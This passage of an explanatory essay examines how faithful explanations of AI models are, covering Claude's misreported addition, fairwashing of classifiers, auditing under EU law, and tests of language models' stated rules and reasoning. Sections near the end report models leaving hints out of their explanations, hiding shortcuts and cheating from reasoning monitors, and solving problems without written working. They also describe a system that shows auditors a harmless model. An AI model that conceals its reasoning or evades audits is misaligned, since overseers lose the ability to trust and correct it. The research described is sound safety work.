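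Neither description explains why GPT-J gets almost 20% of two-number sums below 100 wrong, since an exact Clock would get them all right. Both studies also ran most of their interventions only on sums that the model answered correctly. The models in these studies read a number such as 226 as a single symbol. A model that reads one digit at a time has to combine the digits and may well use a procedure closer to the one children learn.

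### A strange method can be correct everywhere

A procedure's resemblance to human reasoning is no guide to whether it depends on a regularity in the dataset. Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network compares cosines, which nobody does to add, yet it answers all 12,769 questions correctly. Those are its only possible inputs, so it is easy to check. Bench-Capon's welfare network checked whether the applicant was the patient's spouse and had paid contributions, which any official would find sensible, but it would have awarded the benefit to 30-year-olds.

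A language model has endless possible inputs, but Lindsey and colleagues found Claude's addition features active in very different texts. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of 38 or 39 minutes had begun at minute 6. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. So Claude uses the last-digit path for more than typed sums. This doesn't show that the whole method works for every sum, because that would require good size estimates for all of them.

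### "Carried the 1"

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had reached 95. The model replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. The researchers traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before.

The reply is very plausible, since it describes the method taught in schools. It is also partly right, because the model combines the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit. But the graph contains no carrying step and no separate sum of the tens digits.

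A reader who believed the reply would check the model's arithmetic for forgotten carries and would have no reason to test sums without a carry, such as 32 + 54. But a size estimate that is too low could still give 76 instead of 86. In 36 + 59, forgetting the carry and estimating too low can both give 85, so that mistake wouldn't reveal which method the model had used.

Lindsey and colleagues argue that the model learned to add and to explain in different ways. Training adjusted its weights until its sums came out right, whatever method it used. It learned to explain by imitating people's written explanations, which describe carrying. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) adds that a model computes its self-explanation separately, after the answer, and may never use the values that led to the answer. Claude could have written its reply knowing only the number 95 and school arithmetic. This account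 is convincing, but the published graph traces only the answer, so it doesn't show where the reply came from.

People misreport their own reasoning too. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers who chose between identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices from general ideas about why people choose things, rather than by observing their own thinking. Claude's reply seems to have a similar origin.

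The kind of task is more unusual, because people can usually report correctly how they add. The shoppers were wrong about an influence they hadn't noticed, but a person who adds 36 and 59 in columns writes down the 1 or holds it in mind, so readers are used to trusting this kind of report. The model describes the same step, but researchers have not found it in the model's computation. A model's report is easier to check than a person's, because researchers can trace and change the computation behind an answer and compare it with the report. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) explores whether training can bring the report and the computation closer together.

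When a model writes out the columns before it answers, the carry is part of the text, and the model can use it to work out the next digit. It might still get the digit in some other way, so we need to test whether it uses the written carry. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable experiment with four-digit sums, which changes the carry into one column and keeps the rest of the arithmetic fixed. If the model uses the carry, the digit it writes in that column should change too.

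## Rule sets that hid the use of race and gender in bail decisions

Nobody designed Claude's account of carrying the 1 to mislead people, but a company that needs approval for a model has a motive to pick an explanation that makes the model look better than it is. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built such explanations for a bail classifier and measured how many law students trusted the classifier after reading them.

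In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant may wait for trial at home. The judge should release only people who seem unlikely to flee or commit another crime. Lakkaraju and Bastani used records of about 32,000 defendants whom several state courts had released on bail between 1990 and 2009. Each record had 37 features, such as age, race and past arrests. Defendants who had fled or committed a new crime counted as risky.

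### A classifier designed to be unacceptable

The researchers asked 47 law students which features a classifier should use and which it should leave out. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted it to use prior jail time and prior failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. One of its rules classed an African American man as risky if he didn't pay rent. The classifier was 83.3% accurate on held-out defendants.

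This classifier was a set of if-then rules, not a neural network. Because students could read the rules, the researchers could measure how many trusted the classifier when they knew how it worked.

To explain the classifier, they used a program that fits rules to a model's outputs. It starts with a pool of conditions that are common in the data and searches for the rule set $R$ with the highest score:

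$$\max_R\ \underbrace{\lambda_1 f_1(R)+\dots+\lambda_4 f_4(R)}_{\text{readability}}\;+\;\underbrace{\lambda_5 f_5(R)}_{\text{fidelity}}\;+\;\underbrace{\lambda_6 f_6(R)}_{\text{wanted features}}$$

The readability terms favour rule sets that have few conditions, overlap little and cover many defendants. The fidelity term falls with every disagreement between the rules and the classifier. The last term counts the wanted features that appear in the rules. The weights $\lambda$ set the importance of each term. The program also limits the number and length of the rules.

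The original program has only the first five terms. Lakkaraju and Bastani added the sixth and removed every condition about race or gender from the pool, so the rules couldn't mention either.

The resulting rule set agreed with the classifier on 98.2% of the test defendants, or all but about 140 of roughly 8,000, even though it used information the classifier didn't. In felony cases, one rule classed defendants as risky if they had at least one earlier arrest and had once failed to appear in court, but the classifier didn't use failures to appear.

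### Perfect fidelity without the feature the model uses

Lakkaraju and Bastani's first theorem is that an explanation can have perfect fidelity to a model and still leave out the prohibited feature that the model uses. They prove it with an example. Suppose each person has a permitted feature $x_1$ and a prohibited feature $x_2$, and the two are equal for everyone. The model $B$ and the explanation $E$ are

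$$B(x_1,x_2)=\mathbf{1}[x_2\ge 0], \qquad E(x_1,x_2)=\mathbf{1}[x_1\ge 0].$$

Since $x_1 = x_2$, either both features are at least 0 or both are below 0, so $B$ and $E$ give the same output for every person and the fidelity is 1. But $B$ uses only the prohibited feature, and $E$ mentions only the permitted one.

If everyone in one ethnic group lives north of a town's river and everyone in another lives south of it, the rule "refuse people from the north" perfectly reproduces a model that refuses everyone in the first group.

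The explanation and the model can differ only on inputs that never occur in the data. For example, the explanation outputs 1 for the input (1, −1), while the model outputs 0. So the explanation is faithful to the model's outputs for real people, but not to how the model produces them. Rules proved under a constraint such as $a = b$ have the same weakness.

In the same example, someone could also make a model that doesn't discriminate look discriminatory. If the model uses only $x_1$, a rule about $x_2$ still has perfect fidelity to it. An explanation program that isn't designed to mislead might choose either rule by accident, because fidelity doesn't show which feature the model uses.

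Real features are rarely identical, so a second theorem covers approximate matches. Let $d(F,G)$ be the share of people on whom $F$ and $G$ disagree. Let $B_+$ be the model closest to $B$ that avoids the prohibited features, and let $E_+$ be the best rule set for $B_+$ that avoids them too. If $E_+$ and $B$ disagree about someone, then $B_+$ must disagree with at least one of them, so

$$d(E_+,B) \le d(E_+,B_+) + d(B_+,B).$$

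If an unrestricted rule set $E$ disagrees with $B$ on 1% of people, and $B_+$ disagrees with $B$ on another 1%, then $E$ disagrees with $B_+$ on at most 2%. Suppose leaving out the prohibited features lowers the fidelity of a rule set for $B_+$ by at most 0.5 points. The restricted rule set $E_+$ then disagrees with $B_+$ on at most 2.5% of people and with $B$ on at most 3.5%. A misleading explanation with high fidelity therefore exists whenever the permitted features contain nearly all the information that the model gets from the prohibited ones.

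### What the students trusted

Lakkaraju and Bastani showed 41 of the law students either the classifier or one of three explanations of it, chosen at random. They asked each student, "would you trust the underlying model enough to deploy it?"

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity (%) | Students who trusted the classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | yes | no | 100 | 9.1 |
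| Explanation with both | yes | yes | 98.9 | 10 |
| Explanation with neither | no | no | 97.3 | 70 |
| Explanation with only the wanted features | no | yes | 98.2 | 88 |

The groups were small. The percentages correspond to 1 of 11 students, 1 of 10, 7 of 10 and probably 8 of 9, which leaves one of the 41 students unaccounted for. The main effect is still unlikely to be chance, because if the explanation had made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 1 of 11 and 8 of 9 would occur in fewer than one in a thousand studies.

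But the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. Lakkaraju and Bastani think mentioning the wanted features probably increased trust, though this study is weak evidence for that. The evidence that leaving out race and gender increased trust is much stronger. The reasons students gave for their answers also focused on race and gender.

The researchers had warned all the students that the explanations showed only correlations, not causes. Most students whose explanations didn't mention race or gender trusted the classifier anyway. The study can't show whether the warning helped a little, because there was no group without it.

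Another six students could ask the program for different explanations of the classifier, such as separate rules for each race or gender. Only one of them trusted the classifier. This is encouraging, but with six people, the true share of people who would trust it could be anywhere from almost zero to more than 60%. The result also depends on users asking about race and on the program giving accurate answers.

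The theorems also apply to neural networks, because they depend only on a model's outputs. The search for misleading rules needs only outputs too, so anyone can run it on a network. But the rules it finds might have lower fidelity. The researchers built the bail classifier with the same program as its explanations, so both had the same form, and a network's behaviour may be much harder to imitate with a few rules.

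The study also has no baseline for a network, because students couldn't have read one. They would probably depend even more on the explanation.

 

### Rule lists that look fairer than the model

A rule set with perfect fidelity can hide which features a model uses, but it reproduces any difference in outcomes between groups. If the model refuses bail to more women than men, the rules do too. Rules can hide that difference only if they give some people a different decision than the model does.

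Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how few disagreements this can take. They use "fairwashing" to mean creating the false impression that a model respects ethical values, and they imagine a company that does this because it fears an audit. They measure unfairness as the gap between two groups' chances of a favourable output:

$$\text{gap} = \big|P(\hat y = 1 \mid s = 1) - P(\hat y = 1 \mid s = 0)\big|$$

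where $\hat y$ is the output and $s$ is the group, such as men or women. Their program, LaundryML, labels a set of people with the model's outputs and then searches for a rule list that minimises

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{gap} + \lambda K,$$

where $K$ is the number of rules. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on looking fair and less on matching the model. After finding the best list, the program removes one of its conditions from the pool and searches again, until it has 50 lists. The researchers did this with 12 combinations of $\beta$ and $\lambda$. From the lists with at most half of the model's gap, they chose the one with the highest fidelity.

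The researchers tested LaundryML on two random forests, which are models that combine the predictions of many decision trees. One predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the other predicted whether an offender in Florida would reoffend within two years.

| Data | Groups | Model's gap | Rule list's gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 |
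| Reoffending | Caucasian and other | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 |

The reoffending list's predictions differ from its model's for about one person in four, so an auditor who asked for its fidelity would have good reason to reject the list. The income list is more worrying, because an auditor could easily accept a fidelity of 0.908 as normal for a short explanation. In an appendix, Aïvodji and colleagues report that LaundryML also found suitable lists for a neural network trained on the income data.

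Explaining a single decision is easier still, because the rule list only has to match the model's output for one person. The researchers tried this for 2,634 women who had received the unfavourable output from the income model. For each woman, they found a list that gave the same output and had no gap among similar people.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) extended the tests to four datasets and several kinds of model, including deep neural networks. The main explanations were logistic regressions with less than half of the model's gap, yet their fidelity was above 92% for income, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit default. The credit default result is weaker evidence because those models had gaps of only about 0.01 to 0.04, which left little to hide.

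Testing such an explanation on new people might not expose it, because its fidelity and gap were usually similar for people it hadn't been fitted to. Explanations could also carry over from one model to another. One explanation agreed with a neural network on 95% of people and with three other models on 93% to 95%. However, that explanation concealed very little, because it only had to keep its gap below 0.05 on a measure where the network's own gap was 0.06.

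These studies show how easy fairwashing is on standard datasets, not how often companies do it.

### Comparing errors between groups

Suppose a lender's model approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. Two rule lists each halve the gap. List A approves 50 more women than the model does, while List B approves 25 more women and 25 fewer men.

| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap (points) | Fidelity for men | Fidelity for women |
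|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 300 | 200 | 20 | | |
| List A | 300 | 250 | 10 | 100% | 90% |
| List B | 275 | 225 | 10 | 95% | 95% |

Both lists have an overall fidelity of 95%. Comparing fidelity between men and women exposes list A but not list B. To expose list B, an auditor has to look at the direction of the errors. List B's only errors are refusing 8% of the men whom the model approves and approving 8% of the women whom the model refuses.

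Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a detector in *Washing The Unwashable*. For each group, the detector calculates how often the explanation approves people whom the model approved, and how often it approves people whom the model refused. It then computes a single number for how much these rates differ between the groups, and raises an alarm if the number is above a threshold.

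Choosing the threshold is difficult because honest explanations also tend to shrink the gap. Suppose an explanation approves 90% of the people whom the lender's model approves and 10% of those it refuses, with the same rates for men and women. It then approves 58% of men and 42% of women, so the gap falls from 20 points to 16 without any intent to deceive. In general, if the two rates are $T$ and $F$ in both groups,

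$$\text{gap of the explanation} = (T - F)\times\text{gap of the model}.$$

The full gap remains in this case only when fidelity is perfect, with $T = 1$ and $F = 0$. Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate fairwashing while the model itself is unfair. A reduced gap alone therefore does not show that a company cheated.

Shamsabadi and colleagues also tested whether a company that knew about the detector could evade it. One model that predicted reoffending had a gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, the company could escape detection with an explanation that showed no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the fairest explanation that escaped detection had a gap of 0.107. The researchers describe the detector as robust, but this explanation still hides half of the model's gap, about what Aïvodji and colleagues counted as successful fairwashing.

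The detector needs each person's group and the decision they received. With that information, an auditor can calculate the model's gap directly, without the explanation. The main difficulty is getting a representative sample, since people who complain are more likely to have been refused.

### Testing the model itself

Auditors could change a defendant's race in the input and see whether the classifier's output changes, or demand access to the model, instead of relying on rules that imitate it. Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest that causal explanations might solve the problem.

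The 2019 fairwashing study provides some evidence for this reply. Aïvodji and colleagues used an auditing program, FairML, to rank features by their influence on the output. Gender ranked second for the income model but last for the fairwashed rule list. Race ranked fifth for the reoffending model and 13th for the rule list. FairML's results were therefore cause for concern when it was run on the real models, but not when it was run on the rule lists that imitated them.

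An auditor could detect the bail classifier's use of race by changing race in the input, provided they tried it on defendants for whom race makes a difference. This test would not work on a model that has no race input but uses the side of the river in the imaginary town, even though that model would treat the two groups just as differently as one that used race. To find that difference, the auditor would have to compare outcomes between groups.

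These tests also assume that the company answers the auditor's queries with the model it really uses. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes an attack in which a system recognises an auditor's queries because they look unlike the training data. It answers those queries with a harmless model and uses a biased one for everyone else. Importance scores from LIME and SHAP then make the system look fair. Tests that change one feature at a time are vulnerable to this attack because they can create inputs unlike the training data. In the example with $x_1 = x_2$, no real person has an input that distinguishes the model from the explanation.

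An auditor can guard against this by comparing the company's answers with decisions that real people received. *Mitigating fairwashing using Two-Source Audits* (2023) analyses a similar approach, in which a regulator combines the company's official answers with data from a second source. The regulator can easily detect manipulation if it knows how closely the two sources should match, but has no defence if it doesn't. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) still describes it as an open problem to design audits that withstand advanced manipulation.

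Direct access to the model is the strongest option. With a rule set like the bail classifier, an auditor could read the conditions about race. With a neural network, reading the weights wouldn't help much, but the auditor could run any number of tests without the company knowing which inputs they used. The auditor would still have to check that the model they were given produces the same outputs as the system making the real decisions.

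### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. The Austrian court handling the case saw clear signs that this information was false.

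The Court of Justice ruled that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A rule set that replaces race with missed court dates doesn't seem to meet this standard, even with a fidelity of 98%, because the model never applied those rules.

The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over an algorithm isn't enough, but it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is close to an intervention, and could reveal the use of a prohibited feature if the company reports what happens when that feature changes. But the company may be able to choose which changes to report. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points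 out that a decision often has several valid explanations of this kind, which creates opportunities for manipulation.

A person who receives such an explanation usually can't check it. An expert in the Austrian case wanted a list of Dun & Bradstreet's scores from the six months before and after the customer's, so that she could verify the calculation. The Court of Justice ruled that if a company thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An authority with this access could run the tests described above, but the right to an explanation doesn't by itself ensure that anyone does.

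Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right. According to agentliability-eu's guide for businesses, *EU AI Act Article 86*, people can ask an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This could cover cases in which a person makes the final decision with a model's help, as a judge does with bail.

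On paper, the right in Article 86 already applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. But the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, and Article 86 isn't among the exceptions listed in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

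But the rules that classify the relevant systems as high-risk, and the duties that come with that classification, apply only from 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Until then, an organisation could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. It may also lack the information to explain one, because the developer's duty to supply instructions for use is delayed too.

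The same regulation makes it easier to look for unfair outcomes. Comparing how a model treats different ethnic groups requires data on ethnicity, which EU law protects strictly. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems, in exceptional cases, use such data to detect and correct bias. The regulation extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems, under the same safeguards.

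## Language models asked to state the rule they used

The bail rules came from a program that imitated the classifier. A user can ask a language model for its rule directly, and it will nearly always give one. Claude's claim that it had carried the 1 shows that such an explanation can sound right but misdescribe the computation. Most researchers test only the weaker requirement that the stated rule predicts the model's outputs.

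### Rules about lizards and frogs

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) wrote the rules themselves, as Bench-Capon had done with his welfare benefit. The inputs were strings of five words or digits, and a typical rule was "contains the word 'lizard'". They gave a model several dozen strings labelled true or false and asked it to label a new one. In a separate task, they gave it labelled strings and asked it to state the rule in its own words.

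A model can label ordinary strings correctly without having learned the exact rule, so the researchers also tested each model on altered strings, such as ones with "parisian" instead of "paris" or "fro g" instead of "frog". They used 29 kinds of rule and scored each model on the three kinds it classified best. The table gives the results as percentages for three OpenAI models, from the smallest to the most capable.

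| Model | Labelling ordinary strings | Labelling altered strings | Choosing the rule from two options | Stating the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 93.8 | 76.1 | 43.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3 | 99.0 | 89.8 | 44.8 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 93.1 | 100 | 71.9 |

GPT-3 labelled the strings almost as well as GPT-4 but stated the rule only a tenth as often. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even when it had only two options for the rule.

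To make sure that GPT-3 had learned the rules it was asked to state, Sherburn and colleagues trained it further until it was more than 90% accurate on both ordinary and altered strings for ten kinds of rule. All 200 of its attempts to state the rule then failed. Training it on correct statements of nine kinds of rule barely helped it state the tenth. It still never stated seven of the ten kinds correctly, and it was right more than 15% of the time on only one.

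GPT-4's score of 72% is much higher, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 can report the rule it used. The labelled strings were in the prompt when it stated the rule, so it could have worked out the rule from them, as a person would, whatever process had produced its own labels. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this from GPT-4 reporting its own process. They finished most of the work by June 2023, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer models. Current models would probably score higher on rules this simple, though this is a guess.

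### Running a stated rule as code

A model's stated rule can be wrong about the task and still describe the model's own choices. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, measured separately whether the rules were right about the task and whether they matched the model's choices. They gave GPT-4 sets of objects that differed in size, colour and shape, and told it which ones belonged to a made-up category. Before labelling each new set, GPT-4 had to state the rule it had inferred. The researchers turned every stated rule into a short program, checked many of the programs by hand, and ran each one on the same objects.

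For 34 rules that combine features with words such as "and", "or" and "not", the programs reproduced 96.3% of GPT-4's labels. But after the last set of examples, GPT-4's rule was equivalent to the true one for only 15 of the 34. When the true rule was "circle and blue", for instance, GPT-4 gave "large and blue", which fitted 85% of the examples it had seen.

Another 78 rules compared objects with each other, such as "the only blue object". GPT-4's final rule was wrong for all 78, but in a sample of these, its stated rules still matched 95.5% of the labels it had given.

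Loo and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's rules and labels probably come from the same internal representation. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 wrote the rule first and could then read and apply it. Asking for a rule also seems to have changed the labels. On the last quarter of the objects, GPT-4 was 98.7% accurate when it only had to label them and 93.4% accurate when it also had to state a rule. So the stated rules may describe only how GPT-4 labels objects just after writing a rule.

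### Changing the input

A more general test works for any stated rule that makes a prediction. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. When a doctor asks what would change the prediction, the model replies that it would have predicted low risk at 110. To test this, the doctor can change 135 to 110, leave everything else the same and ask again in a new conversation, where the model can't see its earlier answer. If it still predicts high risk, its explanation was wrong.

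The researchers ran this test on seven models, using datasets small enough to first record each model's prediction for every possible input. In one dataset, the models predicted from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000. When the researchers asked for a change that would reverse the prediction, the proposed change worked 97% of the time on average. When they asked for the smallest such change, the proposed change worked only 36% of the time. The failed changes were usually too small to reverse the prediction.

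The 97% is less impressive because many of the proposed changes were much larger than necessary. In a similar task, OpenAI's o3 had to change a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million. In 46% of cases, it proposed the biggest house the dataset allowed, with 10,000 square feet and four floors. That explanation is true, but it gives almost no information about the smallest change that would have been enough.

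One can also change something that the stated rule treats as irrelevant. The output should then stay the same. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a dilemma in which a car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight and explained that, since the groups were the same size, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and the women.

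| Version | Going straight kills | Swerving kills | Stated principle predicts | GPT-5.2 chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | four men | four women | straight | straight |
| Swapped | four women | four men | straight | swerve |

The unstated rule "spare the women" fits both choices. GPT-5.2 answered each version only once, which is too little evidence to establish that it follows this rule, but its answers do show that its stated principle didn't predict its choices. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

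### How much self-explanations help with prediction

The pedestrian example is one of 7,000 pairs of similar inputs that Mayne, Kang and colleagues used to test 18 models. Most of the pairs came from real datasets about patients, employees and bank customers, and differed in one or two features. For each pair, a second model saw the first model's answer to one input and predicted its answer to the other, once without the first model's explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ is the accuracy of these predictions without explanations and $A_1$ the accuracy with them, the score is

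$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

For example, if explanations raise the accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the gain is 30%. A gain of 0 means the explanations don't improve predictions, and a negative gain means they make predictions less accurate.

All 18 models had a positive gain, between 11% and 37%. The gain varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. An explanation counted as highly misleading if all five models that made predictions got the answer wrong after reading it. This happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, most often with small models.

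A positive gain could arise without self-knowledge, so the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another company's family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and by less for the other families. The drop was consistent, which is some evidence of self-knowledge, but explanations from a different model that happened to agree still provided around nine tenths of the gain.

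### Stated safety rules

Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four language models for their rules on refusing 45 kinds of harmful request, then sent them such requests in new conversations. Llama-3.3-70B's stated rule for 36 of the 45 kinds was to always refuse, but its behaviour matched those rules only 21% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini matched its rules 80% of the time overall, but for 13 kinds of request it gave no rule clear enough to test.

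These figures are good evidence that "I always refuse" was false for Llama, but weaker evidence of how well the models know their own rules. Some models stated more flexible rules, such as refusing unless the request has an educational purpose. Mittal's scoring treated the harmful requests as meeting no such exception, so every rule predicted a refusal. All the mismatches came from these requests, so a model that refused all of them would have had none, whatever rule it had stated.

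### Planted hints

Another way to test an explanation is to influence the model's answer deliberately and check whether the model mentions the influence. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in the example questions so that the correct answer always came first. The models' answers shifted towards the first option, and their explanations didn't mention the pattern.

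*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives an example in which a model judged whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. With the answer options in one order, the model called the sentence plausible, explaining that any footballer may take a throw-in. When the options were swapped, it called the sentence implausible, explaining that midfielders like Silva don't usually take throw-ins. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, but the model didn't mention the order of the options in either one.

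Later tests used reasoning models, which companies train to reason at length in writing before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young tested 12 models with public weights on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a newer model from the makers of R1. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

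A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it when they answer. But the final answers may simply be short summaries that leave out most of the working. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

The exact percentages depend on how acknowledgment is judged. Young tried three ways of deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint, and on the same 10,276 cases the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. That difference is much smaller than the gap between the best and worst models, but large enough to make ranking models with similar scores meaningless. The percentages also depend on the kind of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6%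 of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and that removing a comma can be enough to change its answer. This is a problem for the method because the test would wrongly count a model's explanation as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint, even if the hint didn't cause the model to switch answers. The heart disease and pedestrian tests have the same problem, and the remedy is to repeat each question many times.

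Mayne, Kang and colleagues raise a different objection, that newer models follow planted hints less often. A model that ignores the hint neither passes nor fails the test, so the method yields less evidence as models improve. Their own test avoids this problem because a model should always change its answer when a relevant fact changes.

### When training discourages the explanation

Developers often use a second model to check an AI agent's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. This only helps if the agent keeps mentioning the misbehaviour in its reasoning, and training can easily make it stop doing so.

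*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and the second may be easier to learn. Anyone judging the run by the written reasoning alone would have seen a big improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had already found that a model deliberately penalised for writing about cheating learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating.

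A model's written working can also omit an influence even when training does not penalize what the model writes. Chen and colleagues trained models with rewards that made them exploit hints more often. According to Young, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. The reward depended on the answer, so training did not encourage the models to describe how they had found it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, reported in December 2026 that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing out any steps, including ones that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models in the test was problems that would take such a student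 about 6 minutes.

In the same tests, recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often they leave things out in ordinary use. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the Institute conclude that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

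If a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, the steps probably contribute to the answer. If it can solve the problem without them, it may write the steps only for the reader and get the answer in some other way. Given these results, GPT-6 Astra's written working on a 6-minute problem is weaker evidence of how it got the answer than an older model's would be.

### Whether self-explanations are built to sound right

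Agarwal and colleagues argue that language models produce plausible explanations because of how companies train them. The models first learn to imitate human explanations, then learn from human ratings, which favour answers that people find clear and convincing. Nobody compares the explanation with the computation behind the answer at either stage. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the demand for user-friendly explanations may even make the explanations less faithful.

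The first part of this argument is convincing, and it fits Lindsey and colleagues' account of why Claude described carrying the 1. The warning is more doubtful because Agarwal and colleagues offer no measurements to support it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues also found signs of the opposite when they tested versions of one model, Olmo 3, from different stages of training. Its explanations seemed to become more useful for prediction during the later stages, when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant.

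Herrewijnen and colleagues agree that self-explanations are highly plausible and that their faithfulness is doubtful, but they think the explanations can still be useful as arguments for a person to weigh. For example, a model could list the clinical evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor can check each item against the patient's records, so it hardly matters whether the list reflects the model's computation.

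This works because the list is about the patient. An auditor who asks whether a model used an applicant's race, however, needs a true statement about the model, and a well-argued case for the decision would not answer the question. Herrewijnen and colleagues seem to accept this, since they also write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". Their proposal is therefore a limited defence of self-explanations, which it would use to present claims that someone else can check rather than to report how the model decided.

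### Reporting preferences learned in training

The best evidence that models can describe themselves comes from experiments in which they can't guess the right answer from common sense or read it in the prompt. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. "Macbeth", for instance, chose between flats that differed in five features, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had a random weight $w_i$ between −100 and 100 for every feature and chose the option with the higher total

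$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the option's value for feature $i$. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

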